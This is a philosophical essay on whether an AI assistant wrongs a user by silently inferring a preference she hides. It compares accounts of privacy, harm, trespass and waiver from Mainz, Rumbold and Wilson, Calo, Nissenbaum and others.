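# Whether Modeling a Concealed Preference Wrongs a Person If It Is Never Acted On

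## What does it mean to model a preference that someone is hiding?

People keep some of what they want to themselves, and others often work it out anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, systematic writing about privacy is usually dated from 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis objected to what American newspapers printed about private lives. Their complaint was mainly about publication. A narrower question is whether someone wrongs a person by working out what that person is hiding, without acting on it or telling anyone. This question has long applied to friends, relatives and employers, and now also applies to software that estimates what its users want.

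Suppose Mara works in her family's firm. She wants to leave but hides it, telling everyone she is content there. She uses an AI assistant for letters and spreadsheets, and also asks it how long a notice period usually runs and what flats cost in another city. From her questions, the assistant reaches a credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1) of 0.9 that she wants to leave. It never mentions this estimate, and nobody reads it.

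Ordinary evidence is enough to reach a credence of 0.9 that Mara wants to leave. Suppose one person in ten in her position wants to leave, so the odds start at 1 to 9. She then asks four questions, each three times as likely to come from someone who wants to leave as from someone who is content. If the questions are treated as independent pieces of evidence, each multiplies the odds by 3. Together they multiply the odds by 81, giving 9 to 1, or a credence of 0.9. Any one of the questions alone would raise the credence only to 0.25.

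It is easy to read too much into a number like this. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) describe a model that gives an 80% probability that a label fits a person. The label applies if the designer sets the cut-off at 79%, but not at 81%. They also object to models that infer a complicated trait from data that are readily available but barely relevant to it. Wanting to leave a family firm is a complicated trait, since a person can want to go and also dread going. In Mara's case the estimate is correct by stipulation, so she cannot complain that it misdescribes her, though a real user often could.

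### Four things that can happen to a fact about Mara

1. *Observing evidence.* Mara types her questions and the assistant receives them.
2. *Inferring the preference.* The assistant moves from those questions to a conclusion that she did not disclose.
3. *Storing the inference.* The estimate stays in a user profile, say, after the conversation ends.
4. *Using or disclosing it.* The assistant starts to suggest job advertisements because of the estimate, or the company behind it sells the estimate to a recruiter.

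The first three happen to Mara, but the fourth does not. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, make similar distinctions for chatbots such as ChatGPT. They built a tool that extracts what a user said from their exported chat history, then draws conclusions from it, each with a confidence score. In their illustration, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions that she woke up with a fever again, and says she can still send some work to a client that night. Those are observations. The tool infers from them, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill. Monteiro and colleagues treat making an inference, keeping it and passing it on as separate matters, which a user might want to control separately.

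An unused inference here means one that its holder never deliberately acts on or discloses. The word "deliberately" is needed because an inference might affect the assistant's replies even if the assistant never decides to use it.

There are two main positions on where in this sequence a wrong can begin, and one puts it at the inference. On this view, inferring personal information that someone did not mean to disclose infringes her right to privacy, even if every fact used was public or freely shared. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) describes the view as common in philosophy, law and computer science. Its appeal is easy to see in Mara's case, because she went to some trouble to hide her wish, and anyone who infers it learns what she was trying to keep from others.

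Mainz himself rejects the view. He argues that someone who obtained the facts legitimately can infer whatever he likes from them without violating anyone's right to privacy. He also argues that merely having a thought cannot violate a right, although what the thought leads a person to do may. This fits the other main position, that the wrong begins only at use or disclosure, but it is narrower because Mainz argues only about privacy rights, and an inference might wrong a person in some other way.

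Some writers would put more weight on the step in between, storing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* describes "neo-republican" accounts of privacy, which start from the idea that a person is unfree while someone else holds arbitrary power over her, even if that power goes unused. The slave of a good master may have nothing to complain of today, but knows that the master can change his mind. On this view, a profile containing Mara's secret matters for as long as it exists.

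Both camps can agree that if the assistant had tricked Mara into revealing her preference at the first stage, the trick would already be a wrong, and Mainz's permission to infer would not cover what followed. Mara typed her questions freely, so that complication does not arise in her case.

### Concealed, unstated and unknown preferences

A person conceals a preference from someone when she takes steps, or would take steps, to keep them from knowing about it. Mara could tell her oldest friend that she wants to leave and still be hiding it from her father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about privacy in general, which several philosophers analyse as a three-place relation between a subject, a set of propositions about her, and the people she wants to keep from knowing them.

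Mara has taken no steps to hide her preference from the assistant in particular, and may never have thought of it as something that could find out. The words "would take steps" cover this situation. Mainz gives a parallel example in Jones, who bores his neighbour with details of his pickup truck without realising that owning that model strongly predicts how he votes, which he would rather the neighbour did not know. Jones conceals his politics in the relevant sense even while he talks about the truck. In this example, then, Mara would have asked her questions somewhere else had she known what they revealed. If she would not have minded the assistant knowing, she would be concealing her preference from her family but merely not stating it to the assistant.

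Preferences that are merely unstated, rather than hidden, are a much easier case. Mara likes short answers but has never said so. She would if anyone asked, so an assistant that infers this preference saves her the trouble of stating it.

A person may also have preferences she does not know about. Perhaps a year earlier Mara had not yet admitted to herself that she wanted to go, though her questions were already beginning to suggest it. She could not have been hiding a wish she was unaware of, and her complaint, if she had one, would be that someone else recognised it before she did. This does not seem far-fetched. One of the 18 ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues said the tool had revealed patterns in the user's own behaviour that would not have been apparent from rereading the chats, and compared it to a journal.

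A person can conceal a preference without being entitled to conceal it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, the legal scholar Richard Posner thought that people usually hide information about themselves to mislead or manipulate others, or for gain. Mara's relatives may be making plans that depend on her staying. If that weakens her claim to secrecy, it does so primarily against them, and it is less clear why a software company should benefit.

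### Harm, wrong and loss of privacy

Harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, while wronging her means breaching something one owes to her in particular, which gives her a complaint that a bystander doesn't have. People often harm others without wronging them. For example, a competitor who wins the firm's best customer by offering a better product harms Mara's family but owes them no apology. It is more contentious whether someone can be wronged without being harmed. Mara's case depends on this question because the estimate makes nothing in her life worse, so any complaint she has must be about a harmless wrong.

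People use "privacy" for both a condition and a right. A person loses privacy when others know, or can know, more about them, but this violates their right to privacy only if someone breaches a duty. *Too Much Info* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2020) illustrates the difference with a woman who invites strangers to observe her at home. She has less privacy than before, but nobody has violated her right, because she invited them.

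One can therefore consistently think that the assistant's inference reduced Mara's privacy but violated no right, and Mainz leaves room for this view. One can also fail to take someone's interest in privacy seriously without violating a right. Some philosophers doubt that there is a separate right to privacy at all. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the so-called right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, over property and over one's own person. Someone who agrees with her would have to ask which of those rights the assistant infringed, and it is not easy to name one.

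### Three accounts of privacy

On the access account, a person loses privacy, or has her right to it violated, only when someone actually accesses the information. Macnish (2016) defends this account in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on the table of a stranger, who has kept it safe and has not opened it. He had no control over the diary during that time, but he does not think he lost any privacy. He does think that taking control of other people's information can harm them, sometimes more than violating their privacy would, but he does not count this harm as a loss or violation of privacy. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt suggest that access theorists mean epistemic access, which roughly requires that a person has come to grasp the information. No human has grasped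 anything about Mara, so the verdict depends on whether the assistant is capable of grasping information, which is disputed.

On the control account, the violation comes earlier, when a person loses the right kind of control over who can access the information. In Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's first definition, the loss must be involuntary and the access unwanted, but nobody has to use that access. The two accounts differ on the bulk collection of internet and phone data by American and British intelligence agencies, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. On the control account, the agencies violated the rights of millions of people, while on the access account they violated the rights only of those whose data somebody looked at. The simple version of the control account gives Mara a grievance as soon as there is a profile that an employee could open against her wishes. But not all control theorists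 accept the simple version. Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, argues that what matters is "source control", which a person has if, when others do learn something about her, she is the right kind of source of their learning it, as she is when she asks someone to read her diary. An unread diary therefore does not diminish her privacy. It seems to follow that an unread profile does not either, unless the inference itself counts as someone's learning something. In that case Mara seems to be the wrong kind of source, since she chose to ask about flats but did not choose to reveal a wish.

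The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity bases privacy on social norms rather than on access or control. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) explains that people have privacy when information flows by the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, schooling or work. A complete norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (with consent, say, or in confidence). Inferring the information does not avoid the norm. If the norms let Facebook receive a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then working it out from a list of friends is a prima facie breach, even if Facebook obtained the list properly. Similarly, if workplace norms require that the news that someone wants to leave come from her, when she chooses to give it,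 then the assistant's inference is suspect even though the assistant passes it on to no one. But Nissenbaum counts a norm as legitimate only insofar as it serves the purposes and values of its setting, so the existence of a custom does not settle the matter. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also accept that some flows fall under no norm at all, which leaves it indeterminate whether they are appropriate. What an assistant may conclude about the person typing could well be one of these, since the practice is so new.

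### Why machines that learn preferences run into concealment

People guess at each other's hidden wants out of curiosity, love or self-interest, but some AI systems do it because of the way they work. Writing down in full what a person wants is very hard, so researchers have developed methods for learning it from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a goal, in the form of a numerical reward, and searches for behaviour that achieves it. *Inverse* reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the goals that would best explain it. An assistance game makes this inference part of a shared task. The person and the machine both succeed to the extent that the person gets what she wants, but at the start only she knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from her words and actions as it helps.

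The general user model, which Monteiro and colleagues adapted for their tool, is a related but less formal approach. It turns records of someone's activity into statements about that person, each with a degree of confidence, that an AI assistant can use as background. The user need never see the statements when they are used this way.

Any such method needs a way to weigh what people say about themselves. Suppose that Mara also tells the assistant that she is content at work. People who want to leave a family firm say this too, so the remark doesn't rule out that she wants to leave. If every contented person would say it, and nine in ten of those who want to leave would also say it, the remark multiplies the odds that she wants to leave by 0.9. The odds fall from 9 to 8.1, and the credence falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. A system that took her at her word would predict her less well and, if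 its task is to help her get what she wants, might help her less well too. So engineers who train a system to be right about what people want are also training it to infer preferences that people hide, whether or not they intend to.

Wanting to conceal something is itself a preference. If the system's target is everything Mara wants, the target includes both her leaving the firm and nobody's knowing that she wishes to. How badly these conflict depends on whom she wants to keep the secret from. If she minds only about her family knowing, an assistant that works out her secret and stays silent has not gone against anything she wants. If she also minds about the assistant knowing, then by reaching 0.9 it has frustrated one of her preferences while learning another. People frustrate each other's preferences every day without wronging anyone, so this alone does not give her a complaint.

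## Can a person be wronged by something that leaves them no worse off?

Mara's assistant works out one secret from four questions. A purer test is a watcher who learns everything about someone, does nothing with it and never gets caught. In an essay in The Point, the writer Lowry Pressly imagines a bored hacker halfway around the world who sees every keystroke a person types, including bad drafts and strange searches. She never uses any of it, and the person's reputation, career and peace of mind don't change. Pressly also mentions the more familiar example of an unseen voyeur who watches someone in the shower.

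Pressly came to the question through Krzysztof Kieslowski's film *Three Colors: Red* (1994), in which a retired judge who lives alone listens in on his neighbours' phone calls without recording them. Valentine, a young woman who finds out, calls it disgusting. She goes to warn one of the neighbours, but sees his wife and daughter at the house and decides to say nothing for the family's sake. Pressly shares her sense that the judge has wronged these people, but he can't identify any way their lives have gone worse. Either the neighbours suffered a harm that is hard to see, or the judge wronged them without harming them.

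### Looking for a hidden harm

Whether the hacker harms anyone depends on what makes a life go better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* lists three accounts of a person's interests that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. On hedonistic accounts, only the quality of a person's experience matters. On desire-fulfilment accounts, a person's interests depend on whether she gets what she wants. On objective-list accounts, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

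Hedonism implies that nothing bad has happened to the hacker's target, because he feels nothing. If he found out and felt sick about it, that would be a harm, but the discovery would have caused it.

In his essay "Death," Thomas Nagel objects that if only experience counts, a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back suffers no misfortune as long as he never learns of it. Nagel thought it more natural to say that discovering a betrayal hurts because betrayal is bad than that betrayal is bad because discovering it hurts. Pressly makes the same argument and extends it to watching. He adds that if the harm were only the feeling of violation, a victim would feel violated because he felt violated, which explains nothing.

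This is a good argument that discovery does not create the problem, but a weaker one for a hidden harm, because people could also be hurt to discover that someone had wronged them without harming them. Betrayal also requires a trust to break, and nobody had trusted the hacker, who is a stranger, with anything. The comparison with betrayal would fit Mara's case better if the company behind her assistant had promised not to draw conclusions about her.

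Desire-fulfilment accounts of well-being support a claim of harm more directly. Mara wants nobody to know that she wishes to leave the firm. If somebody does know, her desire is frustrated and her life goes worse to that extent, even though she never feels it. But without some limit, these accounts count far too many things as affecting a person's well-being. In Parfit's example, someone meets a stranger with a serious illness, hopes he will recover, and forgets about him. If the stranger later recovers, it seems odd to say that the well-wisher's own life has gone better. Parfit therefore considered a version in which only desires about one's own life count.

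It isn't obvious whether a wish for concealment passes this test. The wish is frustrated by a state of someone else's mind, and the mind of a hacker on another continent seems no more a part of Mara's life than the stranger's recovery is. But the wish is about Mara and how other people relate to her. Parfit treated the wish not to be deceived by others as a desire about one's own life, and that wish too can be frustrated without the person noticing. A wish for concealment seems similar enough to pass as well, most clearly when Mara wants to keep something from people she lives and works with.

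Even so, people often want concealment only as a means to something else. If Mara wants secrecy because her father would be hurt, or because the firm might push her out early, then an observer who will never tell anyone deprives her of nothing she wants for its own sake. Whether the desire account gives her a complaint against that observer depends on whether she would still mind if she were certain that nothing would come of it, and people would differ on this.

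The assistant's credence rose gradually as Mara asked her questions, which raises a further difficulty for the account. If her desire is that the assistant not know, a defender of the account has to pick the credence at which the assistant counts as knowing. If the harm instead grows with the credence, her first question about notice periods already harms her a little.

Even if Mara's wish for secrecy passes all these tests, the result is still only a harm. Her desire, however strong, does not by itself show that anyone had a duty to satisfy it.

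An objective-list theorist could put "being known against one's will" on the list of bad things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Parfit's examples of possible items include a similar one, being "deprived of dignity". But a theorist who adds "being known against one's will" because spying is an affront already assumes that spying wrongs people, and so cannot use the harm to support that judgement.

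The same difficulty affects definitions of harm from legal philosophy. Joseph Raz proposed that to harm someone is to diminish her prospects, and the hacker diminishes no one's prospects. Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to an interest. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, points out that on Feinberg's view a trespass the owner never notices can set back an interest without affecting the owner's prospects, so secret watching might too. We could instead measure harm against what a person is entitled to, but Edwards observes that any violation of a right could then count as harmful. We would then need to know whether Mara had a right against the inference before we could say it harmed her.

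Pressly answers that being known changes what a person can be. He thinks a self consists partly of how other people see it, unlike a crow's skull on a desk, which stays the same when a passer-by sees it through the window. While a man's interest in graffiti is secret, he might still turn out to be someone who never cared for it. Once the hacker has read his searches, he can no longer be that person, at least for her.

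This account makes the harm very common, because a friend who hears the secret in confidence fixes the self just as firmly. Pressly at first accepts this and says consent isn't the issue, but in the end he allows that permission may be essential. He is also unsure whether the harm lasts once the knower forgets or dies. The possibility that closes is in the hacker's mind, and her target can take up graffiti or drop it as before, so it is hard to see what he has lost.

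### Calo's two kinds of privacy harm

Courts often require proof of actual harm before they will consider compensating anyone for a breach of privacy, so lawyers have a practical reason to define that harm. *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2010) argues that the vast majority of privacy harms fall into two categories. *Subjective* privacy harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, along with the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that accompanies it. *Objective* privacy harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person, as in identity theft. Calo compares the two to assault and battery, which in law are the apprehension of unwanted contact and the contact itself.

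Neither category requires a human observer. In one of Calo's examples, the police assure a psychologist that no officer will read her session notes. Instead, a program will scan them for mentions of illegal drugs and send the patients fines. Calo thinks it would make no sense to rule this out as a privacy harm. He also counts inference as "observation", as when someone makes an observation about a person from what he already knows. So he could not dismiss Mara's complaint just because her observer is software, or because it inferred her wish without seeing it directly.

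Her case falls outside both categories for other reasons. She does not suspect that the assistant has formed an estimate, so she has no unwanted perception of being observed. If she did suspect it, Calo would count her unease as a subjective harm, even if she were mistaken. No one has used the estimate against her, either. On his account, then, an inference that stays undetected and unused does no privacy harm.

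However, Calo counts a negative judgment as an objective harm, as when a neighbour hears gossip and thinks less of someone, because the judgment is external to the person being judged. If Mara's father worked out that she wanted to leave and silently concluded that she was disloyal, that would seem to be a harm on Calo's account, even though he did nothing about it. An estimate of what she wants doesn't include a negative judgment, though a label such as "unreliable employee" would come closer to one.

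Calo considers an employee who looks at someone's record, forms no judgment and is never found out, and a Peeping Tom whose victim never learns of him. On his theory, neither does any privacy harm unless the person finds out. He admits that people bristle at the thought of someone being secretly watched in the shower. His explanation is that people who hear the story know about the watcher and, in sympathising with the victim, imagine that she knows too. They also imagine the moment when someone catches Tom and the victim feels shame and fright.

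To support this, Calo imagines an inventor with a telescope so powerful that she can watch the private lives of beings on a distant planet. She sees everything a Peeping Tom would see but can never affect them. This doesn't trouble Calo. He adds that memory and imagination already let people watch others in this way.

The telescope example changes who is being watched as well as the chance of discovery. The beings live on another planet, and most readers have no settled view of what anyone owes to life there. If the telescope pointed at a particular woman's bathroom in the next town, some of the unease would probably return, even if the inventor were guaranteed never to affect her. Memory is a better comparison for an unused inference. A former lover can dwell in private on what he once saw with permission, and it is much harder to say what he does wrong than what the voyeur does wrong.

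Calo distinguishes privacy harm from privacy violation and holds that either can occur without the other. Someone with a paranoid delusion suffers the harm though nobody is watching, and the hidden Peeping Tom commits a violation that does no harm. So Calo's account leaves open whether Tom wrongs the woman he watches.

### The stranger who takes a nap

Suppose a stranger lets himself into Mara's flat while she is away, sleeps in her bed and leaves. Nobody learns of it, and it has no discernible effects. Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher of law, used a case like this against Mill's harm principle, under which society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Edwards quotes him saying that such wrongs "are not harmful on any plausible conception of harm", although any plausible form of liberalism would let the state punish them.

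Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) replaces the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's own remark that each individual is sovereign over his body and mind. Under this principle, the state may coerce people only if their conduct wrongfully interferes with the sovereignty of others. The nap does interfere, because it is up to Mara who sleeps in her bed, and the stranger decided without her. This explanation doesn't require Mara to have lost any comfort or opportunity, or even the stranger to have learned anything about her.

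One reply is that the intuition is a response to risk. Edwards grants that the stranger wrongs the owner, but points out that the stranger arguably creates an unjustified risk, since an occupant he believed was on holiday might be at home. Even a tiny risk is hard to justify when the possible harm is great and there is little reason to take it. Something similar may be true of the hacker, who might change her mind about keeping quiet.

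The reply may well explain why the law should forbid harmless trespass, but it is less convincing about what the stranger did to Mara. If she found out, her complaint would be that he had been in her bed, and proof that he had tracked her flight and known she was abroad would not satisfy her. Ripstein, as Edwards quotes him, objects that an account based on preventing harm cannot adequately explain "the wrong I commit against you".

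Edwards also describes a less direct way in which harm can make a harmless act wrong. An expert who speeds along a deserted open road may endanger nobody. But a speed limit that applied only to bad drivers would fail, because novices tend to think they are experts. If a general limit is justified for that reason, the expert acts wrongly by breaking it. One could similarly defend a general rule against inferring concealed preferences by arguing that nobody can be trusted to judge which inferences will stay unused. Such a rule would be very burdensome, since people could hardly deal with each other without guessing what the other person wants. And if Mara's complaint depended on the rule, the unused inference would wrong her only if the rule was justified.

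Another reply is that the intuition responds to bad character. Valentine calls the judge's eavesdropping disgusting, and perhaps her disgust is at the judge himself. Calo mentions the thought that the Peeping Tom is morally worse off for doing what he knows to be wrong. On this reading, something is wrong with the watcher, but the person he watches has no special complaint.

We can test the reply by supposing that the napper is kind and exhausted, sincerely believes that Mara wouldn't mind, and washes the sheets before he goes. People may judge him less harshly, but he should still have asked Mara, so the nap seems to wrong her whatever his motives were. The same test gives a different result for inference. A colleague who keeps a file on Mara out of spite and an old friend who notices over dinner that she seems restless may reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The colleague's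 behaviour is troubling, but the friend does not seem to have wronged her at all. This suggests that much of the unease about inference is about why and how people do it, which leaves critics of inference with more to prove than critics of trespass.

### What would an inference have to enter?

Trespass can be a wrong without damage because the law defines it by unauthorised entry. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 case that appears in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, the defendant went onto another man's unenclosed land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, and the trial judge held that this was not a trespass. The appeal court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry onto another's land is a trespass and that injury to the land affects only the amount of damages.

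The surveyor also gained information, but the court based its decision on his entering the land. That reason would not have applied if he had worked out the field's size from a public road. The hacker is like the surveyor who entered, because she gets into a computer that isn't hers. The voyeur intrudes on a room where someone is undressed, and the judge in the film listens to calls that nobody meant him to hear. Someone who thinks all three wrong their victims can explain the wrong by how they got their evidence. Mara's assistant got its evidence from Mara, so it is closer to a surveyor who calculates the field's size from what anyone can see from the road.

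Courts have sometimes read "entry" strictly. *Property and Projection*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes two cases in which owners tried to stop others from projecting images onto their buildings. Both courts refused to help, because light is intangible and the projections had done the properties no economic harm. These decisions concern property law and do not settle the moral question. Still, a projector sends light onto the owner's wall, while the assistant sends nothing to Mara when it moves from her questions to its estimate.

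Ripstein's idea of sovereignty might help here because it is broader than property and covers body and mind. However, Tadros (2011) argues that interference with sovereignty is only part of what makes conduct a proper object of the criminal law, and that harm matters independently. He also doubts some of Ripstein's applications of the idea, such as the claim that someone who touches an unconscious person takes over her powers for his own ends. Tadros finds this odd because a person in a coma has no power to do anything. It is at least as hard to say which of Mara's powers the assistant takes over, since she can still choose whether to stay and whether to tell her family.

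To use the trespass analogy, a critic of inference has to identify something that belongs to Mara, that she did not hand over with her questions, and that the assistant enters without her permission. The obvious candidates are the facts about her, and her mind. If the critic chooses the facts, he has to explain how she keeps a right over the assistant's estimate when it is a conclusion drawn from facts she gave freely. If he chooses her mind, he has to explain how the assistant could enter it by doing a calculation somewhere else.

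## Does the right to privacy forbid drawing an inference from facts fairly obtained?

Mara typed her questions freely, so she has no grounds to object to the assistant receiving them. If she has a right against its estimate, she must have kept that right even after providing the evidence. Mainz thinks the right to privacy doesn't include this. Under what he calls the Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

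In the first example, Smith tells Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis, and sends pictures of himself attached to the machine. Tom is a doctor and knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys. Smith doesn't know this. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work properly. Smith would rather Tom didn't know that, but he volunteered one premise and anyone may look up the other. Tom hardly seems to violate Smith's rights by putting the two together.

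The case of Jones's pickup truck replaces the doctor's deduction with a statistical model. Jones's neighbour Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public databases to see what predicts how people vote. He is surprised to find that owning Jones's type of truck is a very strong predictor of voting Republican. Tim already knows about the truck because Jones talks about it in the driveway, so he uses the model to estimate how likely Jones is to vote Republican and gets a high probability. Mainz thinks this doesn't violate Jones's right to privacy either. He points out that Tim doesn't make the inference in his own head, and thinks it would be strange if Tim violated Jones's right by believing an output he couldn't explain.

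### Can legitimate steps add up to a violation?

Mainz models his argument on Robert Nozick's theory of justice in property. According to Nozick, a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps, however unequal the result. Mainz applies the same reasoning to information. He thinks that whether Tom may know about Smith's kidneys depends on how Tom came to know, not on whether Smith wants him to, and that Tom did nothing illegitimate to find out.

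The usual objection to Nozick's theory is that it allows great inequalities of wealth, which many people find unjust. Mainz thinks his own principle escapes this objection, because few people think it unjust that one neighbour knows a lot about Jones while another knows nothing, and one neighbour's knowing doesn't use up the information.

A more serious problem is that the inference is itself one of the steps, and the critic disputes its legitimacy. The comparison with Nozick therefore can't establish the principle without an independent reason to think that inferring is innocent. Mainz offers the reason that thoughts alone violate no rights, citing Thomson's claim that nobody violates a man's right to privacy simply by knowing something about him. The principle then depends on whether that is true, and the comparison with Nozick adds little support either way. Mainz replies that even if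 some thoughts do wrong people, he would only have to narrow his principle, because in Tim's case the computer does the inferring. That reply would also cover Mara's assistant, provided it has no thoughts of the relevant kind.

Innocent steps also may not always add up to something innocent. A man may glance at Mara as she passes him in the street. But if he glances at her on every street she walks down for a month, he has been following her, even though no single glance was objectionable. Mainz could answer that following someone requires a plan, and that the plan makes the glances illegitimate. But then a person's purpose in gathering facts can matter, as well as how he gets each one.

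Mainz argues instead from waiver, the voluntary giving up of a right. When Smith tells Tom about the dialysis, he waives his right that Tom not learn of it. Logicians describe information as "closed under entailment", meaning roughly that whoever has some facts also has whatever those facts entail. Mainz concludes that a person who waives her right over some information also waives it over anything that others infer from it. However, Mara's questions don't entail that she wants to leave, since some contented people would ask all four. Together with facts about how people behave, they support only the conclusion that she probably wants to leave.

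### Can someone waive a right by accident?

Rumbold and Wilson (2018) argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that a person can waive a right only by intending to. Suppose someone going on holiday gives a neighbour the key to his back garden so that the neighbour can water the flowers. The key also gives access to the swimming pool, but the neighbour would violate the owner's rights by swimming in it against his wishes. Similarly, someone who discloses one fact may let others work out another. Unless she meant to make the other fact public too, she keeps her right to privacy over it.

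Rumbold and Wilson's main case is Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To promote genetic research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, not realising that an expert could find the disorder in it. A researcher called Brian finds it and goes to the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy. She may have been naive, but she doesn't lose the right that way, just as a driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in the car doesn't lose ownership of it.

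In both Annabel's case and Smith's, a person discloses a fact, and an expert combines it with a general truth to learn something the person wanted to hide. Most readers will probably judge Brian more harshly than Tom, but that is because Brian told the newspapers. If he had noticed the disorder and told no one, the case against him would be much weaker. Annabel's case is therefore poor evidence that an inference alone can violate a right.

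In Rumbold and Wilson's other case, Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces her disorder from the stories she tells. On their view, Holmes infringes her right to privacy as soon as he makes any effort to deduce it, even if he tells nobody. They admit that this is surprising, and that people make such inferences constantly. For example, someone might taste a friend's coq au vin and realise that his claim to have spent the summer training as a chef must be false. They still accept that if we know that someone is trying to keep a fact private, we infringe her right by inferring it from what she has made public.

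They soften this considerably. A duty lapses when nobody could fulfil it. The dinner guest can't help knowing once he has tasted the dish, so he does nothing wrong by knowing, though he may still have a duty not to tell others. People also remain free to judge whether Annabel is wise or modest, because her character is not a private fact that she can disclose to some people and not others. And the right doesn't cover facts that nobody had reason to think the person wanted kept private. On this basis they would allow researchers to estimate from public tweets whether people have flu, but not whether people are suicidal, as the charity Samaritans tried to do with its Radar app. They also distinguish infringing a right from violating it. A detective who works out a suspect's secrets infringes his right to privacy, but doesn't violate it if the investigation justifies the infringement.

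Mara can choose whom to tell that she wants to leave, so her wish is the kind of fact Rumbold and Wilson want to protect. But they would also require the assistant to have had reason to think she wanted it private. She never said so, and the best evidence that she has something to hide is the estimate itself. For their rule to apply before anyone makes the inference, it has to work with kinds of fact. Most people who want to leave a job would rather their employer didn't know, so the assistant might have had reason to avoid the question before it knew anything about Mara in particular. But that is a better reason to think she would hide the wish from her family's firm than from the assistant. If the assistant did have reason to think she would mind its knowing, then on this view it infringed her right by forming the estimate, even though it never used the estimate. People can sometimes say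 they couldn't help noticing something, but a company that could have built its software differently may have less claim to that excuse.

### Mainz's replies

Mainz holds that people can waive a right without intending to. Some philosophers treat consent as an act of communication, so what a person permits depends on what she conveys, not only on what she intends. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz give the example of someone who thinks he is asking for coffee in a foreign language but actually asks the listener to paint his car. If he has consented to this, people can give up rights by accident.

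This is a reasonable objection to the general premise, but it doesn't show that Jones waived anything. Jones communicates that Tim may know about his truck, but not that Tim may work out Jones's politics. Mainz comes closer to showing a waiver when he remarks that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, and could be more careful. This may be true of Mara, but carelessness is not a kind of communication, so a separate argument would be needed to show that it waives a right.

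His other reply is that the intentional view leads to absurd duties. Suppose that before Jones moves in, Tim knows that trucks predict votes, and knows he won't be able to stop himself from inferring Jones's vote if he learns what Jones drives. Tim then seems to have some obligation to avoid learning it. He would have to look away when Jones comes home, and cover his ears when Jones, who loves talking about the truck, starts to describe it. If Tim had all the facts but reasoned too poorly to connect them, he might even have a duty not to take an introductory logic course. Rumbold and Wilson can't excuse him on the ground that the inference is unavoidable, because he can avoid it by looking away.

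Rumbold and Wilson could say that such a duty is too demanding. Mainz thinks this fits badly with a right important enough to forbid inferences. He adds that duties normally become too demanding only after someone has done a good deal to fulfil them, so Tim should at least have to make some effort. But Rumbold and Wilson explicitly reject a stringent view of rights. They allow other considerations to override the right to privacy in a range of situations, and they suggest that a duty may lapse when fulfilling it would take unreasonable trouble. On their view, then, Tim may have a weak reason to look away, which the ordinary activities of a neighbour easily outweigh.

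A duty to avoid learning something isn't always absurd. Rumbold and Wilson imagine neighbours having a personal argument so loudly that one can't help overhearing, and think one should still try not to follow the details. Many people would agree, though they might call this good manners rather than something the neighbours have a right to. Thomson took this view of a similar case, where she thought stopping to listen was at worst "Not Nice".

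The disagreement about Holmes is mostly one of intuition. Both sides agree on what the intentional view implies and find it surprising, but they disagree about whether that is reason enough to give up the view. The disagreement about waiver is more open to argument, but Rumbold and Wilson haven't shown that accidental waiver is impossible, and Mainz hasn't shown that Jones or Mara waived a right by accident.

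Even if nobody ever waived a right by accident, that would not show that people have a right against inference in the first place. To support such a right, Rumbold and Wilson borrow from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who bases the right to privacy on an interest in reasonable control over how one presents oneself to others. Mara could appeal to this interest, because she presented herself as contented and the assistant now rates her otherwise. But Marmor claims only a *reasonable* measure of control, and people who disagree about Holmes are likely to disagree about what is reasonable.

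### Losing a right through carelessness

Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that people can have privacy rights over inferences, but thinks they can lose privacy rights without intending to. He calls this forfeiture, to distinguish it from waiver. A person negligently forfeits a right to privacy if three conditions hold:

- she should have been aware of a somewhat substantial risk that others would learn what she wants kept private;
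- she failed to take reasonable precautions;
- given that failure, requiring others to act as if she still had the right would unduly impinge on their interests.

If she was aware of the risk and disregarded it, the forfeiture is reckless.

According to Hanin, someone who forfeits or waives a right over some facts doesn't give up the right over every inference from them, especially sensitive inferences that are hard to predict. He mentions a study which found that people's choice of Instagram filter can predict indicators of depression, which hardly anyone choosing a filter could foresee. Mara has a weaker claim, because anyone who asks about notice periods and flats in another city can guess what a listener would infer. Her best answer is that she didn't think of the assistant as a listener, and whether that is a good answer depends on what users can fairly be expected to know about such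 systems.

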